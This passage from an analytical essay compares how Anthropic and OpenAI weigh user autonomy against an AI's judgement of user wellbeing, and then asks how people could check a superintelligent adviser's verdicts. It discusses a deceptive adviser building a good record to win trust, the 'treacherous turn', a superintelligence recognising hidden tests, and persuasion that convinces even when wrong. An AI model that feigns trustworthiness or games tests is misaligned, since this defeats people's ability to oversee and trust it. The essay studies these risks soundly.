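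Anthropic wants Claude to show this concern for users "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Claude should not encourage people to rely on it unless they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This standard resembles a modest version of the ideal adviser. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life, such as that flattery is corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. This is sensible guidance for conversations about break-ups and job offers, but it would help less with a form of attachment that nobody has ever had, because people have not accumulated any wisdom about it.

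The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the AI assistant as fundamentally a tool. OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and to minimise harm. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it preferred to make as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In an earlier announcement, OpenAI said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

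OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue on their own. If models decided which instructions to obey according to what OpenAI thought was good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for very many people.

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably want much the same response to someone who has decided to leave a secure job and asks for help with the resignation letter. The model might mention a risk and then help. The companies differ mainly in how much weight they give the model's own view of what is good for the user. Anthropic gives it more, so Claude may notice a harm that the user has missed, but its mistaken ideas about flourishing could also do more damage. OpenAI's emphasis on autonomy reduces the damage a model's mistaken values could do, but users must rely more on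 their own judgement of what is good for them.

Both companies wrote these rules for current models, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or stop it, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training may have left a model with harmful values or mistaken views. These reasons would apply more strongly to a superintelligence. As in the calculation, greater competence would not remove the doubt about what training had taught the model to aim for.

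### Ways to check part of a verdict

A superintelligence could build a record on questions that people can check, such as which couples will separate. But an adviser with other aims would also want to answer those questions correctly, to gain people's trust. A perfect record might therefore show that the adviser was competent but not that it was honest. In the calculation, such a record would raise the chance that a change was good from 7% to about 8%.

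Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a seemingly cooperative system starts to pursue its own aims. Danaher compares his reasoning with sceptical theism, a response to the argument that a good God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that God knows so much more than people do that suffering that looks pointless may have a purpose they can't see. In a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher notes that critics think this reply has devastating consequences for what people can know. He thinks the same problem arises with superintelligence. If good behaviour could never count as evidence of good aims, people could watch a superintelligence behave well for centuries and be no closer to knowing whether to trust it.

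An adviser's record can provide evidence about its aims if the adviser cannot tell which of its answers people will check, and if an adviser with other aims would sometimes answer differently. For example, people might set three hidden tests, each of which an honest adviser always passes and an adviser with other aims fails half the time. Passing all three would raise the chance that the adviser is honest from 80% to about 97%. Its endorsement would then raise a 1% chance to about 21%, compared with 7% before the tests. But a superintelligence might recognise the tests, and each one it recognised would lose most of its value as evidence.

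Explanations offer a different kind of check on a superintelligence's verdicts. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of someone whose loan application seems excellent but is rejected by every bank for reasons nobody can discover. It argues that systems which take over social functions should be transparent, and also predictable to the people they govern. Even a partial explanation of a verdict about welfare may show where it depends on values. The couple may be unable to follow the superintelligence's forecasts, but if it tells them that losing the sense of being singled out doesn't matter because nobody would miss it, they can see exactly what they disagree with. They should be more cautious about an explanation that merely convinces them, because a superintelligence could get them to agree even if it were wrong.

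A small, reversible trial of a change can be worthwhile even when the change is probably bad. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that permanently losing jealousy would leave the couple 50 units better off if the change is good for them and 50 worse off if it is bad. If it has a 7% chance of being good, adopting it permanently gives an expected loss of 43 units. Now suppose they can try it for a month, losing 1 unit if it is bad, and keep it only if it is good. If they can reliably tell which it is by the end of the month, the trial gives an expected gain of about 2.6 units. They would have good reason to accept the trial and refuse the permanent change, although the superintelligence had given them the same evidence for both.

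A month would not reveal slow effects on a marriage, and a society without jealousy might develop customs that nobody could predict from one couple's experience. The couple would also need to know that the change was reversible, preferably from a source other than the superintelligence.

Rost considers a limited form of superintelligent authority that people would have to renew at regular intervals. A similar rule could apply to changes in people themselves, as long as each change wore off before they decided whether to renew it.
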